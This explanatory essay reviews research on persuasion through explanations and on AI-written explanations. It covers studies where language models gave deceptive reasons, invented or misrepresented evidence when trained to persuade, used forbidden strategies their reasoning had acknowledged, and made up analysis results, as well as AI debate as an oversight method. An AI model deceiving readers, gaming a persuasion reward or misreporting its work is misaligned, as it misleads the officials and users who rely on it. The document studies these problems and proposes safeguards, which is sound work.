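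| Charles and Kendall | Yes, by counting rows | Any mix of two actions | Averaging rival stories |
| Ambuehl and Thysen | Usually, with the right chart | One of two advisers | Rejecting contradicted graphs |

Ten years of results are compatible with almost any claim about a chief executive, and one ball is compatible with both models of the urn. People in those tasks can't reject an explanation outright, so they have to judge how improbable it makes the data. Ambuehl and Thysen's participants could instead ask whether a relationship existed at all. Fit therefore describes behaviour best when data are scarce and random, the case Schwartzstein and Sunderam had in mind.

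Ambuehl and Thysen's results are harder to reconcile with Charles and Kendall's. Charles and Kendall's chain narrative implies that BLUE and ON go together, but in the data they don't. About 70% of Ambuehl and Thysen's participants could detect a contradiction of that kind, yet the chain narrative misled many people who could see the whole dataset.

One likely reason the results differ is the form of the data. Ambuehl and Thysen's charts showed each relationship directly, whereas Charles and Kendall's participants had to work it out from a list. Another likely reason is that Ambuehl and Thysen's participants always saw two conflicting graphs, so they could tell from the disagreement which part of the data to check. People who hear only one story don't get that hint. The stakes also differed. According to Ambuehl and Thysen, someone who made the worst possible choices in the main sample of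 an earlier version of Charles and Kendall's study lost only 33 cents. But raising the stakes made no difference in Ambuehl and Thysen's own experiment, so money is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Whether experiments find that people average explanations depends partly on whether the design allows it. Ambuehl and Thysen required participants to follow one adviser, so their results don't show that people would refuse to average if they could. They chose this design because voters in a referendum and managers with rival plans often face the same restriction. A saver deciding how much to put into shares does not, and may act on two explanations at once.

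Participants who were free to compromise between models did so quite often. More than half of the beliefs in Aina and Schneider's experiment did not match any single model's answer, so their results are closer to Charles and Kendall's than the headline findings suggest. Aina and Schneider also cite Musolff and Zimmermann, who find that people rely on a single model more often when the calculation is more complex.

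The evidence supports Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory more strongly for persuaders than for receivers. Advisers fit their stories to the facts and moderated their claims when a rival explanation fit well, much as the theory predicts. Receivers tended to favor explanations that fit better, but they made many errors and often gave some weight to more than one model. The assumption that people will consider any explanation that fits well enough remains largely untested, because the experimenters chose which explanations participants could hear, and participants had no background knowledge they could use to dismiss them.

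The factorisation formula in Eliaz and Spiegler's theory correctly predicted which way each causal story would push people who believed it. The theory's other part, the rule that people adopt the most hopeful story, did much worse, and the theory's predictions about politics depend on that rule. A public that followed it would swing between hawks and doves. If past policies had been an even mix of hawkish and dovish, a cautious public that couldn't tell which camp was right would instead choose a policy about 41% hawkish, which gives a 53% chance of regime change whichever story is true.

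## Explanations written by AI: what studies have measured

The advisers in those experiments were people or simple computer programs. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write an explanation of almost anything in seconds, and researchers have begun to measure how these explanations affect readers. To test Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory directly, researchers would have to give the AI and the reader the same data, let the AI change only the interpretation, and see whether readers prefer interpretations that fit the data better.

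Most studies have not tested whether AI can persuade people just by explaining the observed data. In the largest experiments, the AI could introduce its own facts, so the results combine the effects of new information and interpretation. Other studies keep the data fixed but measure what AI analysts conclude, not what readers believe. None of these studies measured how well the AI's explanation fit the data.

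### Reasons to believe a false headline

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong about half the time, and could change their rating. About half the participants saw only the verdict. The others also saw a reason for it, written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI.

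An AI's wrong verdicts, given without reasons, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The verdict alone therefore had more than twice the effect of the added reason. A theory in which people judge explanations by how well they fit the data cannot account for the effect of the verdict alone, because a verdict without a reason gives people no explanation to judge.

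Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing ratings by 0.40 points more on true headlines and 0.29 points more on false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty, as fake news does. A simpler possibility is that people who had already rated a headline about right had more room to move their rating toward a deceptive explanation than toward an honest one. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the effect of adding reasons to a wrong verdict.

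One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". In the deceptive explanation, GPT-3 wrote that the organisation was launching a national bus tour to publicise a campaign. Readers who believed this gained a new supposed fact rather than a new interpretation of one they already knew. Even a real bus tour would not have proved the headline true. Participants seem to have noticed such gaps, because explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less persuasive. Scoring high on a test of whether people question their first answer gave participants no detectable protection.

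An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also included trivia. One of its examples mislabels the statement "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. The 2025 results leave out the trivia.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested more than 200 people on tasks in which an AI recommended an answer and explained it. Participants trusted persuasive explanations of wrong answers almost as much as ordinary explanations of right ones. Most said they relied on the explanation more than on the facts or their opinion of the AI. Participants were easiest to mislead on hard tasks, as the theory would predict if they had no good explanation of their own to compare with the AI's. Those who repeatedly caught the AI misleading them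 gradually trusted it less.

### Advice when the facts are on the screen

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a study by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began inside the British government, came closer to testing interpretation alone. BIT gave 3,793 British and American adults several short scenarios, each designed to bring out a well-known error of judgement. Some participants had no AI help, while others had to send at least one message to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini before answering.

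| What the researchers varied | Effect without AI | Effect when people had to consult the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A non-refundable payment of $300 or $30 for the worse of two meeting rooms | 29 points more kept the room after paying $300 | 16 points more |
| Whether the more reliable route to the airport had led to a missed flight | 32 points more switched to the less reliable route | 10 points more |
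| A random number, 50,000 or 100, shown before a guess at daily births in the US | Median guess 24,000 higher | Median guess 2,000 higher |
| Whether a pointless third option appeared beside two magazine subscriptions | No increase in choice of the dearer one | An increase |

The AI could help with the births question by supplying the figure, about 9,900. The decisions about the room and the route needed no new facts, so the AI could help only by giving people a better way to think about what they already knew, for example by pointing out that money already spent shouldn't affect the choice of room. Another version of the chatbot, which encouraged people to reflect but didn't give answers, had no significant effect on the choice of room and helped less with the route.

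In the magazine scenario, an online subscription cost $59, and print and online together cost $125. Half the participants could also buy print alone for $125, which nobody has a reason to do. Marketers add such a decoy to make the bundle look like a bargain, and it worked better on people with AI advice. When BIT tried out the chatbot, it could identify the decoy, explain correctly that the decoy pushes people towards the bundle, and then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice. When there was no decoy, the chatbot could describe the bundle's price as a trick to influence the buyer, which pushed people towards the cheaper option. BIT concludes that AI can supply "a specious rationale for an unsound choice", though it isn't certain that this explains the decoy's stronger effect.

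Both explanations fit the price list well, because each makes it look like something a clever marketer would write. But neither helps buyers decide whether they want to read the magazine on paper. A reader who judges an explanation by how well it fits the facts can miss that the recommendation doesn't follow from it.

The improvements may partly reflect who dropped out of the survey. Of the people without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult it, and those who left differed from those who stayed. People also didn't visibly learn from the advice, since the groups did equally well when BIT took the AI away and gave them new scenarios about sunk costs and decoys.

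### Political persuasion with a supply of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models which position to argue for and randomly assigned them one of eight strategies. They then compared participants' opinions with those of people who had not had the conversation.

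The most successful strategy was to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. It is the strategy most like offering a new interpretation, but it reinterprets a person's values rather than a set of data. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence for or against the theories of Schwartzstein and Sunderam or Eliaz and Spiegler.

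The counts of claims also don't separate information from interpretation. Hackenburg and colleagues counted checkable statements, whether or not the participant already knew them, and a conversation with more facts may also contain more explanation of what those facts mean. They randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so other features of the fact-heavy conversations could account for part of the persuasive effect.

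About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions were less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI set up to be as persuasive as possible would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 factual claims per conversation, nearly 30% of them inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

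Lin and colleagues published similar experiments in *Nature* in December 2025, with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. Both teams concluded that these systems persuade mainly by accumulating factual claims, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. Nature Asia (2025) reports that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A rational receiver would allow for the one-sided choice of facts and on average would not be moved, so the result suggests that people don't fully allow for it.

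An AI can also persuade without a conversation. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 participants, in which written messages changed attitudes on policies such as a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In a conversation, the AI can answer objections as they are raised instead of having to anticipate them.

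Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, considers the two December studies good news. If models persuade with evidence and argument, people are responding to the right things, and in the long run the advantage should go to whoever's case best fits the truth. This is more reassuring about facts than about interpretation, because anyone can check a fact, and a model that keeps getting facts wrong will lose its audience. In the founder's record, every fact was correct, but the false story still fit five times better than the true one.

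People can be less persuaded by an AI they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, under instructions not to invent evidence. It persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased, which is also how Schwartzstein and Sunderam's suspicious receiver behaves. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, so suspicion made people less willing to accept what was probably the better answer.

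### Training an AI to persuade

Developers can also train a model to persuade by rewarding it when a listener's belief moves in the intended direction. Cheng and You did this in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), using debates on controversial topics with another AI as the listener. After training, a small model persuaded about as well as much larger ones. They based their framework on Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, in which the persuader decides what to reveal. But the models wrote free-form arguments, so the experiment didn't separate the effect of choosing what to reveal from the effect of interpreting it.

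*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. An AI prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and tried to convince an AI juror to convict. Because the list was fixed, the researchers could tell when the prosecutor invented evidence or misrepresented evidence on the list.

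The researchers rewarded the prosecutor for changing the juror's belief, with a small extra reward for using the correct format. With a sceptical juror, the number of invented facts rose from about one per trial to more than six. In the case of a man who in 1804 shot someone he had mistaken for a ghost, a model claimed, without support in the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a ghost that night. Misrepresentation also became more common. It was among the strategies most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief. Some legitimate strategies, including appeals to logic, were too, but the reward did not favour them.

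The AI juror was far too easy to persuade. Its belief started at 10%, and the trained prosecutors raised it by an average of 86 percentage points. A rational juror with a correct prior would have stayed at 10% on average. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how training changes a persuader than of how much people would believe.

Wei and colleagues then subtracted points when the models used dishonest or coercive strategies. The models used these strategies less than half as often, but were much less persuasive than models trained without penalties. The penalties reduced pressure on the juror more than they reduced distortion of the evidence. Training the models to recognise invented evidence made them nearly perfect at spotting it, but hardly changed how often they used misleading strategies.

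A reader with the list of evidence could catch invented evidence by checking the list. Misrepresentation is harder to catch because the evidence is real and the dispute is about what it means. To catch it, a reader who judges an explanation by how well it fits the evidence would have to ask how likely that evidence would be if the defendant were innocent, which a prosecutor has no reason to mention.

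### One dataset, many defensible conclusions

Wojtowicz argued that it can be hard to find a persuasive case in facts that everyone can see. Several experiments in 2026 show that AI has made the search easy when the data suit statistical analysis.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Agents working on the same question had the same data and were told to be rigorous, but half began with one belief and half with the opposite. Each tried 100 statistical models, in ten rounds of ten, and chose one to report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

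The agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views that had analysed the same data. Shuffling the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

The agents' notes show how this happened. Two of them found nearly the same negative correlation between immigration and support for welfare. The one assigned an anti-immigration view treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The one assigned a pro-immigration view treated differences between countries as a possible explanation, and compared each country with itself over time. Both responses are reasonable. The second agent checked for a confounder, as a careful analyst should, but its only reason to check was that the first result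 conflicted with its assigned view.

There was almost no gap after the first round of analyses. It grew as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when the agent chose which result to report.

A separate AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reports. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, of which 31 were approved by most of their reviewers. The experts judged whether the method was sound, not whether the report had changed their minds, so this is evidence that AI can produce respectable interpretations for either side, but not that readers believe them.

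Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, studied 4,946 analyses by AI agents of three datasets, including one on whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Of 29 human teams that had studied the same red-card data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The agents' conclusions changed only modestly when they were told a hypothesis was plausible or implausible, but much more when they were told to look for support. Between the most sceptical instructions and the most encouraging, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected many of the worst analyses, which narrowed this gap but didn't remove it.

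The two studies' results probably differ because Miao and colleagues made every agent try 100 models. With that many analyses to choose from, even a mild preference can determine which one an agent reports, whereas an agent that runs only one analysis has little choice.

AI agents can disagree about the same data even when they aren't given any beliefs. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses about the same stock market data. The typical answer on whether the market had become more efficient changed sign depending on which of two ways agents calculated the same measure. Whether agents counted dollars or shares accounted for 95% of the variation between their answers on trading volume. The same instructions may also produce different answers, since *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that the results of one data analysis changed when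 the researchers reran it with the same settings.

Gao and Xiao then tried to get the agents to agree. Written reviews by other AIs made almost no difference. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, most of the disagreement disappeared, but largely because they copied those reports. Several AI systems that offer the same explanation may therefore provide little more support for it than one.

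These results make hindsight a more serious problem for readers who judge explanations by fit. Pat could have protected himself from the broker by remembering that she might have called any of 32 records the mark of a good fund, but a person who reads one AI report usually doesn't know how many analyses came before it. To address this, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents run many analyses and record all of them.

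They applied the measure to the human studies of immigration and found that 13.5% of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5% of possible ones. This suggests that the human teams also selected their results, but that inference holds only if the AI agents tried the full range of reasonable analyses. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, agents tried a narrower range than human researchers had. If the same happened here, some ordinary human analyses would have looked extreme.

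### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation can fit the data well without reflecting how the AI reached its answer. In the study by Danry and colleagues, the explanations could not reflect how GPT-3 reached a verdict, because the researchers put the verdict in the prompt. They gave GPT-3 a headline followed by "This is FALSE because" or "This is TRUE because", and it completed the sentence with reasons for whichever verdict it was given.

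Fan and colleagues cite earlier research documenting explanations that misstate a model's reasoning. The newer experiments contain some examples too. In trial runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents wrote confident reports about results they had made up, and others repeated published findings they remembered from training instead of analysing the data. The researchers therefore had the auditor check the complete record of each analysis, including the code and its output, not just the report.

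Wei and colleagues found a different mismatch. They gave some models a list of acceptable and unacceptable ways to persuade. The models correctly noted in their written reasoning which strategies were forbidden, then used them on the juror anyway. Someone who read only the reasoning would have expected an honest argument. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

Checking whether an explanation fits the data can't reveal this problem, because it doesn't compare the explanation with the process that produced it. Sometimes that doesn't matter. Pat can check a sound argument for investing without knowing how the broker came up with it. But people also use an adviser's reasons to predict what the adviser would say if the facts were different, and for that they need the adviser's real reasons.

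People also need to know what an adviser considered and rejected. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, each final report could describe its own analysis accurately without mentioning the other 99 analyses.

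## An AI-written explanation of a policy record for an official

A civil servant who asks a chatbot why employment rose under a job scheme wants an explanation of data available to both. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a review of 200 government uses, found fewer examples in policymaking than in serving the public or running government offices, and only limited use of AI that writes text. AI can summarise earlier policy evaluations and combine evidence from several studies, but most such applications are still experimental, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*.

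The British government gives civil servants guidance on using AI to draft submissions, the documents in which they advise ministers on decisions. Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament in a written answer in June 2026 that officials must read the draft, make sure it is accurate and relevant, and check that all its sources are verified (Parallel Parliament, *Ministers*, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, over 221,000 civil servants took part in AI training that covered drafting advice (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another minister said that legislative drafters mostly use AI to check and criticise their drafts, and that a human drafter remains responsible for the text (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026).

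The American government has more ambitious plans. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation intended to use AI to write regulations. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts regulatory documents. People who use a tool like that are already looking for answers that favor repeal.

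Rules about checking AI's work are easier to find than evidence of how carefully officials do it. One exception is Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, which covers a British tool that sorts the public's responses to a government consultation into themes. The tool's results closely matched those of human reviewers, and the median review took 23 seconds. That may be long enough to confirm that a response is about safety, but not to think of another reason why employment rose. Officials do notice some mistakes. In Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise*, a survey of British public servants, 41.9% had come across errors at work caused by generative AI.

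*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared two reviews of how new technology affects British growth and productivity. Two junior researchers at BIT worked separately from the same instructions in early 2024, one with AI tools and one without. The researcher with AI finished in about 90 hours, compared with 118 for the other, though the AI-assisted first draft was weaker and took longer to revise. Each review cited about 20 studies, but only four appeared in both.

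The two reviews also explained the evidence differently. The one written without AI reported that large firms can more easily afford new technology, while the AI-assisted one reported that new technology can lower costs, particularly for small firms. Egan and colleagues count this as a shared theme, but a minister deciding whether small firms need help to buy technology could draw opposite conclusions from the two reviews. With only one researcher per review, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the AI. The AI tools were also much weaker than today's.

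A more recent trial, Avis (2026), tested three kinds of AI tool on nineteen pieces of research for a programme that supports the British Foreign Office. The tools helped most in the early stages and were less useful for complex questions, which would include most questions about whether a policy worked.

### An invented job scheme

In this invented case, an official will renew a job scheme if the probability that it works is at least 50%. The official's prior is 30%. Employment rose in the region that tried the scheme. By the official's default reading, employment rises 60% of the time if the scheme works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. The fit of this reading is (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 46%, and the posterior is 18/46, or 39%, so the official would let the scheme end.

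An AI adviser drafts the briefing and favours renewal, perhaps because the team that runs the scheme wrote its instructions. It says employment is certain to rise if the scheme works and has a 28.6% chance of rising if it doesn't. Under this explanation, the probability of the observed rise in employment is 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.286) = 50%, which is higher than under the default explanation. The official's belief that the scheme works rises to 30/50, or 60%, so the official renews it.

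An AI writing a real briefing would probably make this argument without numbers, saying that the local economy was weak and little else could explain the new jobs. The employment figures are correct, so an official who checked every source would find nothing wrong.

Figures then arrive from a second, independent region, where employment did not rise. Under the default reading, the two results cancel out and the official should return to 30%. Whether that happens depends on whether the AI has to keep its explanation:

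| Record | Explanation from the AI | Fit of the default | Fit of the AI's explanation | Official's belief that the scheme works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in one region | Original | 46% | 50% | 60% |
| Rise in one region, none in the other | Original | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| Rise in one region, none in the other | New | 24% | 51% | 59% |

The original explanation fits the mixed record poorly because it made a rise certain wherever the scheme works. Under that explanation, only a scheme that doesn't work could have produced the record, and the probability of that is 0.7 × 0.286 × 0.714, or 14%, so the official goes back to the default.

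Suppose the official already knows that a large factory closed in the second region. In its new explanation, the AI writes that a working scheme was certain to raise employment in the first region and have its effect in the second cancelled out by the closure, while a useless scheme had only a 30% chance of producing this record. After reading this, the official is almost as confident that the scheme works as before the bad news.

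With one region, Proposition 1 limited the official's belief that the scheme works to 0.3/0.46, or 65%. With two regions, the default's fit is lower than the prior of either state, so the right explanation could lead the official to any belief. For example, the AI could claim that only a working scheme could produce this record. The fit would be 30%, still better than the default's, and the official would become certain that the scheme works.

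As with Pat's five years of returns, more data alone doesn't protect the official. The second region's figures help only if the AI had to commit to its explanation before they arrived.

### Explanations fixed in advance

An official can run this test without waiting for new figures if the scheme has already been tried in several regions. The official can give the AI some of the results and hold back the rest. Schwartzstein and Sunderam mention this possibility in a footnote, and expect it to reduce the effect of misleading explanations but not eliminate it.

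One held-out region is a weak test of the AI's explanation. If the default reading is true and employment rose in the first region, there is a 48% chance that employment also rises in the second and the explanation passes. With three held-out regions, the explanation helps the case for renewal only if employment rises in all three, which has a 12% chance of happening.

A rule that the AI must never contradict itself isn't enough. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader who plans ahead can get around such a rule by first claiming that the data were inevitable and therefore uninformative. Here, the AI would write that employment in the first region was bound to rise whether or not the scheme worked. When the second region's figures arrive, it would add that only a working scheme could have left employment there unchanged. The two statements are consistent and have a combined fit of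 30%, which beats the default, so the official becomes certain that the scheme works. To prevent this, the official should ask for forecasts of how likely a rise is in each held-out region if the scheme works and if it doesn't.

The AI should also have to choose a single explanation. Otherwise it could supply two in advance, as Aina's politician did, one in which a working scheme raises employment in both regions and another in which it raises employment only in the first. If, in each explanation, a useless scheme never produces the same record as a working one, one of the two will fit the record better than the default whatever happens in the second region, and the official will again be certain that the scheme works.

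People have long known how to rescue an explanation after a bad result. When critics pointed out that some of the companies in *Good to Great* had since failed, Jim Collins replied that a long winning streak is worth studying even if the company can't keep it up. He later published *How the Mighty Fall*. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that he may have been offering a new model, in which the companies did become great and then declined.

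The official should also keep a note of the original default explanation. In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's extensions, the first explanation a receiver accepts becomes the default for judging the next. An official who had adopted the AI's first explanation would compare the second with a default whose fit is 14% instead of 24%, and so would be easier to persuade.

If the official has already shown the AI all the results, the official can instead require it to use the same two probabilities for every region. The AI then can't treat the second region as special, and the highest belief it can produce from the mixed record is 31%. But this rule would also exclude some true explanations, since a factory closure can hide the effect of a good scheme.

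In Barron and Fries's experiment, hiding the company's results from advisers did not help investors, which is discouraging evidence for commitment. The result may not apply to an AI, however, because those advisers knew the true chances of success. An AI that has seen one region's figures knows much less about a second region, unless the second region's figures were published and included in its training data.

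### A rival AI told to argue the other side

The official could ask a second AI to argue against renewal. If it replied that employment was bound to rise anyway, the official would in theory return to the prior of 30%, which is closer to the correct 39% than the first AI's 60%. But if employment had risen in all three regions, the correct belief would be 59%, and the same reply would lead the official to end a scheme worth renewing.

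AI researchers have tested a similar arrangement called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. They hope people can use it to supervise systems that know more than they do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main comparison, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

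Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consulting a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, barely changed accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate readers had started well below the others, so they finished only about nine points ahead despite improving by 16. Their final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found similar results with claims about Covid-19, where debate raised accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser lowered it slightly.

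The theory of competing explanations would predict that these judges return to their priors, but they did not simply do that. The debaters could also introduce new facts, as in most studies of AI persuasion, and that seems to matter. Carro and colleagues' survey of earlier work reports that debate beats a single adviser when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. When the judge has the same information, debate doesn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. This second case applies to an official who sees the same employment figures as two debating AIs.

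Busy officials might let a third AI judge the debate. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates helped some AI judges and harmed others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Results were more favourable in the Covid study, where AI judges given the profiles and beliefs of particular people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for humans.

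Several human judges may be better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not measurably improve accuracy. In panels of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than a wrong one (26% against 18% in panels of three). With different models on the panel, this pattern reversed. A department that wants to use debate should probably have several people record their votes before they meet.

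### Discarded explanations and implied figures

The official could also ask the AI for every explanation it considered. Two regions can produce four different records. If the official divided the initial 30% confidence equally among them, as Pat could have done with his 32, the claim in the briefing would get only 7.5%, and the official would clearly favor the default.

An AI's list may be incomplete or inaccurate, so a log of its work is better evidence than its own summary. The official can also run the AI again on a different record, which Pat couldn't do with the broker. If the AI recommends renewal just as confidently whether or not employment rose in the second region, its recommendation doesn't depend on that data. Repeating the test a few times helps, because identical instructions can produce different answers.

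Another safeguard is to check the figures that an explanation implies. The first briefing implied that employment would have risen in only 28.6% of regions with a useless scheme. If a useless scheme has no effect on jobs, the official can compare that figure with the share of similar regions without a scheme where employment rose. If that share is 40%, as the default assumes, the AI's explanation is wrong. But the AI could accept the 40% and still claim that a working scheme always raises employment. This could raise the official's probability that the scheme works to 30/58, or 52%, which is just enough for renewal. The official has to question that claim too, for example by looking at schemes that careful trials have shown to work.

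Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that knowing something about the true model in this way would constrain a persuader, but leave the analysis to others.

If the explanation is a causal story, the official can check whether the correlations it implies are real. Suppose the AI writes that the scheme created training places and that the training led to jobs. Areas with more training should then have more new jobs, and among areas with the same amount of training, the scheme should make no further difference. Burkovskaya and Starkov expect even naive receivers to reject a story that fails such a test, but they cite an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen in which participants had the relevant charts in front of them, and an official may need an analyst to produce such charts.

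A story can also pass every check because the data leave out a common cause. For example, regions may have joined the scheme when local employers were already hiring. Allocating the scheme to regions by lottery would avoid the problem, but the government has to hold the lottery before the scheme begins.

### How an official differs from Pat

Unlike Pat, who had no one else to ask, an official may have economists, colleagues who have run similar schemes, and an opposition eager to offer another explanation. British departments give approved AI tools to ministers and their political advisers as well as to officials, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026). The theory's assumption that receivers can't come up with explanations themselves is a poor description of a well-staffed department.

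This account of persuasion may describe an overworked official quite well. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, expects AI to help ministers challenge their officials, but warns that ministers could become attached to superficial arguments they picked up from it. A second AI tool adds little if it produces the same explanation as the first.

An AI adviser may also have no stable aim. The broker always wants Pat to invest, but a language model may support renewal in one conversation and oppose it in the next, depending on the wording of the question. The persuader is then whoever wrote the prompt. That could be the team whose jobs depend on the scheme, or the official, who may ask for "the case for renewal" and then find it convincing.

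Removing the aim wouldn't solve everything, because an AI that simply looked for the best fit would conclude that employment was bound to rise.

The theory may also be too optimistic about officials. A briefing often includes background information, so the AI could also change the official's prior, for example by writing that most schemes of this kind succeed. The 65% limit would then no longer apply. Officials may accept a recommendation without judging the explanation, particularly from a tool that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people overseeing AI, found it hard to help judges who could see the output of a system they knew was usually, but not always, right.

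### The worried and the reassuring reading

The worry is that governments are checking for the wrong problem. Officials who verify facts and sources will catch an invented study, but not an explanation that someone chose because it fit the record. AI makes such explanations easy to find, and a second briefing can explain away the bad results that should have discredited the first. Better models may also be harder to supervise. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), success rates in earlier tests of four oversight games fell as the system under supervision grew stronger. Debate did best, but its success rate fell too.

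On the reassuring reading, the official is much better placed than Pat. Governments can withhold some regions' results from the AI, run the same AI on altered records, and ask several people to judge its arguments independently. A human adviser might resent these checks, but an AI can forecast results for fifty regions in minutes. Officials also remain responsible for the advice, and most of them know more about job schemes than Pat knew about funds.

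The reassuring reading depends on officials using these advantages, but the British guidance that Murray described to Parliament asks them only to check accuracy, relevance and sources. Asking the AI for a forecast before showing it the second region's results would add little work.
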